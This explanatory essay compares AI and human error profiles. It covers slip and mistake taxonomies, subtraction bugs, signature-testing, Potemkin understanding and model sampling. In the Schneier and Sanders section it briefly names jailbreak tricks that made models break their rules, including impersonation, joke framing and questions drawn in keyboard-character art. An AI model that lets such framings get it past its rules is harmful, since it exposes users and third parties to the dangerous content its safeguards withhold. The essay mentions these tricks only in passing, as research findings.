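# How the errors of generative AI differ from human errors, and what errors reveal that correct answers do not

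## How people and generative models produce errors

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material after training on very large collections of examples. Language models produce text, and diffusion models produce images. Researchers have begun to compare these systems' errors with people's, including which questions each gets wrong, what the wrong answers look like, and whether any sign of doubt accompanies them. The comparison matters in practice because most of the checks that hospitals, offices and courts use against error developed in response to human mistakes. It also matters to science because an error sometimes reveals something about how an answer was produced that a correct answer would not.

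The words "Finished files are the result of years of scientific study" contain the letter f five times, but readers who count them tend to miss the two in "of". Psychologists call this the missing-letter effect. *What a Simple Letter-Detection Task Can Tell Us About Cognitive Processes* reviews five decades of experiments in which people marked every instance of a letter while reading for comprehension and systematically skipped some of them. Researchers still disagree about why people skip the f in "of". One proposal was that readers search for the sound of f, but "of" ends in a v sound. However, *The role of phonetic processes in letter detection* describes experiments in which people still missed that f even when told to look for v as well.

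Language models have made a different kind of error on the same task. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), Conde, Martínez and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, how many times r occurs in each of 7,790 English words. It miscounted in 1,188 of them, or 15.25 percent. GPT-4o made these errors on isolated words, whereas the reader errs on a short, very common word in a running sentence and would have little trouble with "strawberry" on its own. Later models have improved. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of November 2025 counted the rs in "strawberry" correctly when asked directly, though a misspelling with an extra r could still produce a wrong count.

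### The parts of an error profile

Two systems that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly have the same error rate, but they may fail on entirely different questions. An error profile is a fuller description that covers the pattern of a system's errors, starting with which questions it gets wrong. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67 percent of people answered correctly with "lantern" but GPT-4o often got wrong, answering "torch".

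The wrong answer "torch" is close to the right one, which also shows why the profile should include the form of the wrong answer. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gives a fuller example by comparing how people and models formed the plurals of made-up nouns. Both sometimes overextended an irregular pattern, writing "sungi" as the plural of "sungus". Only the people made typing errors, turned "fomputer" into "computer", or added a stray "yes".

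Errors also vary in confidence and in whether they cluster by topic. A language model's confidence can mean how certain its answer sounds or the probability the model assigns to that answer, and the two may not agree. Errors cluster by topic when, for example, one error in calculus makes further errors in calculus more likely.

The last part is variation between attempts. Someone who guesses gets different questions wrong each time, while someone with a false belief repeats the same wrong answer. An error that recurs in the same form under the same conditions is a systematic error. People make many of these. In the everyday reasoning problems of *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a wrong answer the first time a problem was presented raised the likelihood of a wrong answer the second time by a factor of 3.84.

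### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The standard account of human error sorts errors by the point at which an action goes wrong. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He had examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and explained them with schemas, organised units of memory that each control part of a routine. For example, a driver only needs to form the intention to go home to activate the schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each schema then takes effect when the situation matches its conditions.

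This arrangement frees attention for other things, but it also produces slips. Suppose the driver wants to stop at the fish store, which is off the usual route home. If the schema for the turn-off isn't active enough at the right corner, the schema for the usual route takes over and the driver goes home without stopping. Norman called this a capture error. One of his informants, who had recently been playing cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from "10" to "Jack, Queen, King".

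James Reason, a British psychologist, fixed the wider vocabulary in 1990. In the definitions that the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, slips and lapses are failures in carrying out or storing a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan behind it was a good one. A mistake lies in the judgement behind the plan. In Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book, he divides an action into forming a plan, holding the intention in memory, carrying it out and monitoring progress, and he gives medical examples:

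- A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip, at the stage of execution.
- A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. Lapses are failures of memory, and they typically arise while an intention is waiting for its moment.
- A physician who adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease by the wrong formula has made a mistake, at the stage of planning. Every step goes as intended.

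The distinction between slips and mistakes affects how people find their errors. Norman argued that people can catch a slip only if some monitoring mechanism compares the act with the intention. In a mistake, the act matches the intention, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's remark that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may dispute them even after they are discovered.

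Reason also pointed out that errors take recurrent forms, and that the same situation often leads different people to make the same error. In one example, people are asked in quick succession for the tree that grows from an acorn (oak), the noise a frog makes (croak), another word for a funny story (joke) and another name for a cape (cloak). They are then asked what the white of an egg is called, and most say "yolk".

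### What slips of the tongue show about speech

Researchers' largest collections of slips come from speech, and linguists have used them to work out the order in which a speaker builds a sentence. In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971), Victoria Fromkin, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew on more than six hundred slips that she and her colleagues had heard. Speakers said "teep a cape" for "keep a tape", and "a laboratory in our own computer" for "a computer in our own laboratory". Nouns changed places with nouns and verbs with verbs. The sentence kept its intonation when the words moved, so she inferred that speakers settle the intonation before they choose the words. In her model, a speaker starts from a meaning, gives it a grammatical frame, adds the intonation, looks up words to fill the frame, adjusts their forms by rule and then sends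 commands to the muscles.

The entry on speech errors in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes someone who meant to say "they must be too tight for you" but said "you must be too tight for them". The pronouns changed places, and "they" became "them" to suit its new position. The exchange therefore happened before the speaker had prepared the forms of the words, because otherwise the sentence would have ended in "for they".

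Speakers also produce single words in stages. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim, in *Word Production*, separate choosing a word by its meaning from retrieving its sounds. Saying "dog" for "cat" may be an error in the first step, and saying "cap" for "cat" an error in the second. Dell and Reich (1981), in *Stages in sentence production*, found that wrongly chosen words often resembled the intended word in both meaning and sound, as "rat" resembles "cat", and concluded that information leaks between stages. A rival explanation is that the stages are separate, but an inner editor checks words before the speaker says them and stops "dog" more easily than "rat".

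Collections of overheard slips are incomplete because listeners miss many errors, as Fromkin admitted. Psychologists therefore learned to provoke slips. In one method, people silently read pairs such as "dog bone" and "dust ball", then have to say "barn door" aloud quickly, and some say "darn bore" instead.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them, chosen by how often sequences of letters occur together. The word "strawberry" reaches GPT-4o as three tokens and not as ten letters. (Conde and colleagues print the three as "str", "raw" and "berry", which would spell the word with four rs.)

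Some errors may come from tokens, which many people blame for the miscounted letters. *CharBench* (2025) describes this explanation as a common conjecture still under debate. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) cautions that a model could count the rs in a word by learning how many each token contains and adding them up. Conde and colleagues showed that something like this is possible in practice. After extra training on counting r, GPT-4o's failure rate on that letter fell from 15.25 to 0.74 percent.

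In pretraining, the main stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model can inherit gaps and falsehoods from the text. Training also favours likely continuations, which may be false. When a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact, researchers call this a hallucination.

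To write, the model computes these probabilities, a sampling procedure picks one token, and the token joins the text from which the model computes the next set. Barolo gives an example: after "The study found that", a model might assign 8 percent to "participants", 6 percent to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. Always taking the most probable one gives repetitive prose. Most systems draw at random instead, after adjusting the odds with a setting called temperature, written τ. The adjustment raises each probability p to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

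p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and "participants" is 1.33 times as likely as "women". The ratio rises to 1.78 at τ = 0.5 and falls to 1.15 at τ = 2.

Sampling can also introduce errors, because unsuitable tokens are individually improbable but very numerous. If their combined probability is 1 percent at every step, and the steps are independent, a passage of 100 tokens has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. Developers reduce this risk by restricting the draw to the most probable tokens. They cannot remove the model's dependence on its earlier output, so a wrong name in the first line becomes part of the input for every later line, and the model may write text consistent with the mistake.

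In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further to give answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training techniques. Errors can enter through the standard used to judge answers. If raters like a confident tone, training will make the model sound more confident as well as making it more accurate.

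A reasoning model has also learned in post-training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps become part of the text, so the model can later use, check and correct partial results. If it doesn't correct an error in a step, the error carries over into the answer.

Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes applies only partly to models. An unlucky draw looks like a slip, because the same model would usually have answered otherwise, and a wrong answer that holds most of the probability looks like a mistake. But calling an error a slip requires knowing what was intended. We can ask a person that, while the nearest substitute with a model is to repeat the question many times and see which answer comes up most often. Even this depends on the sampling setting, since a model that always chooses the most probable token should make the same error every time it receives the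 same input.

### How a diffusion model produces an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It learns to do this from pictures that developers have deliberately spoiled. In the usual formulation, a training picture x₀ and a sample of random noise ε combine into a noisy picture

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

where āₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so that the picture gradually disappears. The network receives xₜ, the step number and usually a caption, and it has to estimate the noise. Training reduces the average squared difference between the estimate and the noise actually added.

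To make a new picture, the system reverses this process. It starts with an image of pure noise, estimates the noise in the image with the help of the user's description, removes some of it, and repeats, often tens of times. The early steps determine the broad layout, and the later ones add texture and detail. The whole picture develops at once, whereas a person draws one stroke at a time.

Errors can enter at several of these points. Captions in the training data may omit important details, such as how many objects a picture contains or which one stands behind another. The system may lose the same details when it converts the user's description into numbers. An awkward layout from the early steps limits what the later ones can repair. The training objective measures errors in estimated noise and has no separate term for whether a picture has the right number of parts. Variation between attempts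 comes largely from the starting noise, so the same description can produce a sound picture once and a faulty one the next time. Some newer image generators instead produce pictures from tokens, much as language models produce text.

### The claim that AI errors are of a different kind

In their January 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI errors differ from human errors more in their weirdness than in their number or severity. Their thesis breaks down into four claims, each of which can be tested against evidence.

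| | People | Language models | Evidence against the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Errors come at the edge of what a person knows | Errors are spread fairly evenly over all subjects | Models fail mainly on questions that people also find hard |
| Clustering | One error in calculus makes others likely | Errors do not gather around topics | Model errors bunch in particular subjects |
| Timing | Errors rise and fall with fatigue and distraction | Errors come at seemingly random times | Some condition, such as a long input, predictably raises the error rate |
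| Doubt | Errors often go with an admission of ignorance | Wrong answers come with as much confidence as right ones | Confidence drops on the questions that a model gets wrong |

In their illustration, a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A business that relies on a model for advice would have to check that it reasons correctly about profit, and also that it won't make mistakes about what money is. Some remedies would therefore differ from those that suit people. For example, a user can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which a human adviser would not tolerate.

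Schneier and Sanders acknowledged that some model errors resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's answer, but pollsters know that the wording of a question affects human answers too. Models tend to repeat what was common in their training data, for instance by guessing "America" when the right answer is a less familiar place. Schneier and Sanders compared this with the availability heuristic, the human habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieved facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, as a distracted reader might. Tricks that work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or presenting a request as a joke, also led models to break their rules. So did dangerous questions spelled out in pictures made of keyboard characters, which would not fool a person. Schneier and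 Sanders added that people also make random and incomprehensible errors, but rarely, and often as a sign of a more serious problem.

Their account of human error fits mistakes better than slips. People make slips while doing what they know best, such as driving home or using a copying machine, and they seldom say "I don't know" when they do. A model that fails on something easy can therefore be compared with two kinds of people, those who never learned the subject and experts who were distracted.

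## Why an error can reveal more than a correct answer

Children's subtraction is the classic example of an error exposing a hidden procedure. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger one will correctly answer 34 to 57 − 23. On 53 − 27, the child takes 3 from 7 and 2 from 5 and again answers 34, instead of 26. Only the second answer reveals the child's rule, because the standard method also gives 34 for the first problem.

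John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published the best-known study of such errors in 1978. They were working on a computer tutor that would infer a pupil's misunderstandings from their answers, and they called a small fault in an otherwise sound procedure a bug, as programmers do. Brown, Burton and colleagues had already worked through some examples from addition in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977). One pupil wrote 328 + 917 = 1,345 and 989 + 52 = 1,141, both too high by exactly 100. The pupil correctly carried a one from the units to the tens but never cleared it, and so added it again in the hundreds. A child who counts carries on their fingers and forgets to fold them back would make this error.

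Another pupil's arithmetic looked random to his teacher for much of a school year, and at first to the researchers too. He wrote 923 + 481 = 114 instead of 1,404. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the units digit. He made much the same mistake in multiplication, working out that 8 times 6 is 48 but writing 4. In one word problem, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2,975 and 1,828, but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. His teacher saw only the answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well.

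Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. In Reason's terms, the pupils' errors are mistakes rather than slips, because they carry out each step as they intend. The errors therefore recur, and a diagnosis can be tested by predicting a pupil's answers to new problems.

The 1978 study found a surprisingly large variety of such bugs, as VanLehn recalls in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*. The researchers then built a catalogue of bugs with the help of diagnostic programs that analysed the work of thousands of pupils. In 1980 Brown and VanLehn proposed repair theory, which aims to predict which bugs will occur among pupils learning a skill. However, *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and John Burton, 1992) reported that the diagnostic programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.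 Such a program can fail because the child has no stable procedure, or because the catalogue doesn't include the child's procedure.

### The argument in terms of probability

The table below compares correct borrowing with three faulty procedures.

| Procedure | 57 − 23 | 53 − 27 | 52 − 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow correctly | 34 | 26 | 25 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 34 | 34 | 35 |
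| Add ten to the upper digit but leave the next column as it was | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Write 0 where the upper digit is smaller | 34 | 30 | 30 |

All four procedures give 34 to 57 − 23, so that answer cannot distinguish between them. On 53 − 27 they give four different answers. The general argument has three premises:

1. Many processes can lead to the same right answer. A question usually has only one, so all the processes that succeed have to agree on it.
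2. Processes that go wrong tend to go wrong in different ways, because there are many wrong answers to choose from.
3. An observation supports one account of a process over another to the extent that it is more probable under that account.

It follows that a right answer will often leave the rival accounts about where they stood, while a wrong answer can shift the balance between them a great deal. The third premise comes from Bayes' rule, which for two accounts A and B has the form

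odds of A after the observation = odds of A before it × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals one, the observation changes nothing. An observation is diagnostic if it is much more probable under one account than under its rivals, so that the ratio is far from one.

Suppose that every child slips on 5 percent of problems, and that one slip in ten on 53 − 27 produces the wrong answer 34. A child who borrows correctly then gives this answer with probability 0.005, and a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gives it with probability 0.95. The second child is 190 times as likely to give it, so the likelihood ratio is 190. On 57 − 23, where 34 is correct, both children give that answer with probability 0.95, so the ratio is one and the answer does not help identify which method a child used.

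The correct answer to 53 − 27 can be just as strong evidence as a wrong one. If one in ten of the slips made by the child with the faulty rule produces 26, then 26 is 190 times as probable from the child who borrows correctly. It also counts against all three faulty procedures. But it can't distinguish between correct procedures, since a child who counts up from 27 to 53 also gets 26. So errors are more useful mainly for identifying a particular process, and only when the question is one that the candidate processes would answer differently.

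### Success-testing and signature-testing

Psychologists who study animals have long had the same difficulty, because several cognitive processes can produce any one behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They contrast two ways of comparing minds. Success-testing checks whether the animal or machine solves the problem. Signature-testing looks for errors, biases and other patterns characteristic of one way of processing information.

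The errors of a horse named Clever Hans revealed how he got his correct answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of her NeurIPS 2025 lecture. In Germany in the early 1900s, Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He could do it without his trainer present, and an official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression. His correct answers were about equally likely whether he was calculating or reading faces, but a horse that could calculate would have been very unlikely to fail in those two conditions.

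Mitchell recommends the same attention to failures in AI research, where researchers often report only a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If a model answers 88 percent correctly, she advises them to study the other 12 percent. She also warns that a model can reach a correct answer using a wrong rule, as her group found with puzzles made of coloured grids.

Sinapayen (2021) argues in *Purposeful Failure in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* that a shared success is weak evidence of a shared method, since planes and birds both fly, but in different ways. Sinapayen compares the boundary between what a system can and can't do to a fingerprint, and argues that two systems with different failures at the same task are unlikely to work in the same way. Vision researchers have a related measure, error consistency, which is how much two observers' errors on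 the same pictures overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

The philosopher Sepehr Razavi doubts that signature-testing is as new as it sounds. In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi argues that some of the better studies of whether apes understand other minds had already narrowed the range of hypotheses in the same way. The method could still be a good one even if it is not new.

### Why an exam for people can mislead about a model

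People learn a good deal about each other from correct answers, which is why school exams are useful. A teacher who sees a pupil correctly define a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables will normally conclude that the pupil knows what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people and why it may not work for language models.

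Their explanation starts from the errors people make. Someone could misunderstand what a haiku is in countless ways, but only a few occur in practice. A person who believes the middle line has eight syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to catch the usual misunderstandings.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

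if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one keystone question wrong. The same questions are a valid test for language models when models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model that misunderstands a concept in a way people don't might answer every keystone question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the painted villages that supposedly hid the absence of real ones.

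The condition F_l = F_h is stricter than the test needs. An exam would also be valid for a model whose misunderstandings were quite unlike a person's, as long as each of them led to at least one wrong answer. But the main point stands, and it fits the argument about likelihood ratios. A pass is strong evidence that a person understands because people who misunderstand rarely pass. To draw the same conclusion about a model, we need to know how often a model that misunderstands would pass, and we can't get that from the human pass rate.

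To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example under certain constraints and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, their error score was 0.55, where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing, so they got about 28 percent of these questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

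The measured rates are less certain than the argument, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people a comparable test. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways. But students sometimes recite definitions they can't use. The researchers partly addressed this by requiring models to get several applications right as well as the definition, which improved performance on further questions only modestly.

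### Errors in remembered digits

Figures from a memory experiment can be used to estimate how much an error reveals. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They wanted to test whether models could stand in for forgetful human users, for example in training an AI tutor. In the digit-span task, people saw digits one at a time and had to repeat the sequence, which grew longer from trial to trial. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model, given a plain description of the task, repeated sequences of up to twenty digits without error.

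The researchers therefore had to induce errors. In one set-up, they asked each model to act as a human participant and told it that people have limited memories and make mistakes. On average across models, 87 percent of the wrong answers in this set-up had the same number of digits as the original, compared with 55 percent of people's wrong answers. Models typically repeated the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle, such as 67268827499 for 67260827499, which people rarely did.

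Suppose that someone has a pile of wrong answers and wants to know whether they came from a person or from a model in this set-up. A wrong answer of the right length is 0.87/0.55 = 1.58 times as probable from the model. One of the wrong length is 0.45/0.13 = 3.46 times as probable from a person. Taking the logarithm of each ratio makes it possible to add up the evidence, and natural logarithms give it in units called nats. If the answers really come from the model, each error yields on average

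0.87 × ln(0.87/0.55) + 0.13 × ln(0.13/0.45) ≈ 0.24 nats

in favour of "model". Ten errors yield about 2.4 nats, and since e^2.4 is about 11, the odds of "model" rise by a factor of about 11. The result for any particular ten errors will vary. Nine answers of the right length and one of the wrong length give a factor of 18, while eight and two give only about 3. If the answers come from a person instead, each yields about 0.31 nats in the other direction.

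This calculation treats the errors as independent, which overstates the evidence they provide. Someone who tends to leave digits out will do so repeatedly, so ten errors from one person contain less information than one error from each of ten people. The calculation also uses only the length of the answer and ignores which digits were wrong. If people and models are equally likely to repeat a sequence perfectly, a perfect recall has a likelihood ratio of one. The logarithm of that ratio is zero, so even a thousand such recalls would provide no evidence about whether a person or a model produced them.

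In another set-up, Wang and colleagues gave the model a memory with only four slots, roughly the number of items that psychologists think people can hold in mind. The model read the material, wrote short notes in the slots, and then answered from the notes alone. It often cut the sequence short, giving 31034 for 31034131. This error was also unusual among people. People's errors came in runs more often than those of models told to imitate a forgetful person, but less often than those of models with four slots. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong in 56.1 percent of cases for the imitating models, 71.2 percent for people, and 94.1 percent for the four-slot models.

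The pattern of a model's errors in this experiment depended on how the researchers had set the model up, so nobody could recognise a model by a general rule such as "machine errors are isolated". Some of the evidence also comes from correct digits. A correct digit after a wrong one is 4.9 times as probable from a person as from a model with four slots, whereas a second wrong digit is only 1.3 times as probable from the model as from a person.

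Both set-ups made the models look more human on the study's main measure, which compared how many digits people and models could recall perfectly. For one small model, the four slots raised the similarity score by 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Judged by correct answers alone, the researchers had gone a long way towards simulating human memory, but the errors showed that the models still forgot differently from people. Since both sets of errors came from deliberate interference, they reveal little about how the same models go wrong without it.

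### Competence and performance

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers read too much into machines' failures. The argument relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under given limits. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". An error may therefore reveal a limit on performance rather than a gap in competence.

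When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Yet babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know about gravity, and Firestone suggests that they do so because of poor motor control. He recommends "species-fair" comparisons of humans and machines, which give both similar constraints or adapt the task to each.

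Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They describe anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without good reason and refusing to recognise abilities that differ from human ones. One form of it is to assume that a model's failure on a test always shows a lack of the ability that the test is meant to measure. They discuss several other causes of failure:

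- The test may demand something extra. A small model that can't say which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence may still assign a higher probability to the correct one.
- The model may not be able to compute enough before it answers. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more.
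- One mechanism may interfere with another. Researchers trained a small network on a form of addition, and it learned a general method, but memorised answers continued to get in the way until further training removed them.

Unequal test conditions can also create a difference between people and models. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples before the question, they did as well as people or better.

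Millière and Rathkopf call another form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from people's. They argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. By this standard, errors unlike a person's show that a model works differently, but don't by themselves show that it works worse.

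The essayist Gwern (2020) concluded from early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the great majority of cases where the model had seemed to fail, he eventually found a wording and settings that worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a later example: a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

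Gwern's remark is nearly right if the question is whether a model can do something under at least some conditions, because one genuine success settles that and no number of failures does. But someone who tries fifty wordings until one works may have put part of the answer into the fiftieth, much as Hans's questioners gave him cues with their faces. Millière and Rathkopf treat success and failure more evenly. They write that models can be right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the wrong reasons, so later findings may overturn the evidence from either.

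The first of two good replies to the objection from performance is that it can be tested. If a limit causes an error, the error should disappear when researchers remove the limit, but if the competence is missing, the error should remain. Firestone's example is the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that the competence was missing.

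A dispute over analogies shows how one might test whether a model's error reflects a missing ability or a separate limit on using it. GPT-3 had matched or beaten average human performance on problems such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rearranged the order of the alphabet, GPT models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that a rearranged alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly. If counting is the problem, a model that can use a program to count should improve, but if the models lack the general ability, it should still struggle. Attributing a failure to a separate limit is only reasonable if the limit is named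 in this way, because otherwise no failure could count as evidence against a model.

Errors caused by limits on performance reveal how a system produces its answers, even when they don't reveal what it knows, because those limits are part of the process. The speakers Fromkin studied knew their own language, so their slips were failures of performance. The slips were still good evidence about the order in which a speaker builds a sentence.

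### Errors that different processes share

The second premise of the argument was that processes tend to go wrong in different ways, but sometimes two processes produce the same error. In the table of subtractions, two bugs give 35 for 52 − 27. A teacher who saw only that answer couldn't know whether the child had taken 2 from 7 or had borrowed ten without reducing the 5 in the tens column to 4.

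The same problem affects whole theories. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, modelled subtraction as a collection of separate rules and produced errors by leaving some out or adding rules from other kinds of arithmetic. On more than 1,500 problems that ten-year-olds had worked, their model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that didn't come from misremembered number facts. It also offered a simpler explanation of the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed. The errors were good evidence against the idea that children calculate at random, but much weaker evidence about which theory of the faulty procedure was right.

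Systems as different as people and computers can also share errors. Sinapayen describes a network that was trained to predict the next frame of a video and turned out to be sensitive to some of the visual illusions that deceive people. She takes this as a sign that the illusions may arise from the way both predict what they will see. If so, people and the network have learned a similar task, but they may carry it out differently.

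Different processes can produce the same error, and the usual reply to this many-to-one problem is to look at more errors. Two different bugs could lead a child to answer 35 to 52 − 27, but on 53 − 27 one bug would give 34 and the other 36. A set of errors can therefore identify a process that no single error could. Razavi raises the more serious objection that there may be a strong version of the problem that signature-testing can't overcome. If two processes produced the same answers on every possible test, no study of answers could separate them. Response times might, and researchers can also examine a language model's computation directly, which Millière and Rathkopf recommend for finding out whether some secondary factor caused a failure.

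### Errors that disappear in the next version

Some errors last only as long as one version of a model. GPT-4o had trouble counting letters, but the best models had largely overcome this by late 2025. Mancoridis and colleagues found an inconsistency in GPT-4o that also proved not to be a permanent feature of language models. They had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model released months later, scored 0.03.

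The inconsistency may still have revealed something about GPT-4o, even if later versions don't share it. A child who learns to borrow will stop answering 34 to 53 − 27, but the teacher's earlier diagnosis was still correct. A change between versions can also help narrow down the cause of an error. If the error disappears after developers change only the training, the model's basic design can't have made it inevitable.

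A newer model can also make fewer errors of one kind but more of another. In a further test, models wrote new questions about concepts from a standard exam, answered them and graded the answers. A grade that differed from the expected result counted as a failure. The newer model, o3-mini, did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 0.66 against 0.46 on a scale where 1 is again chance, although it was far more consistent by another measure. A claim about "the errors of language models" therefore needs to name the models and the conditions. It also needs to rest on more than a few memorable failures, because people pass on the strangest ones.

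### When a success is more diagnostic

A correct answer can be better evidence than an error when the rival explanations of how it was produced make success very unlikely. In the digit-span task, people recalled an average of 6.88 digits, while the models repeated twenty without error. A single perfect recall of twenty random digits is therefore strong evidence that the answer came from a machine, or from a person who wrote the digits down. A wrong answer at that length would be much less informative about a person, since almost everyone would give one.

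A much more impressive success came in July 2026, when a language model helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around a given point. If it isn't zero, inputs close to that point all have different outputs, so the map can be undone there. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one completely.

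According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, approached the problem with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map he announced takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. The Jacobian conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and above, but remains open in two. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

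The mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The Jacobian determinant of a map of this degree could have terms of degree up to 18, so about 1,300 coefficients must be zero for it to be constant. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

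Two common explanations of how language models succeed therefore fit this case badly. One is that the model recalls an answer from its training data, but no counterexample was known. The other is that it tries many possibilities until one works, which Tao's count makes very improbable here. A failure would have revealed almost nothing, because mathematicians had been failing at the problem for decades by every method they knew. Under any account of the model, people would have expected it to fail too.

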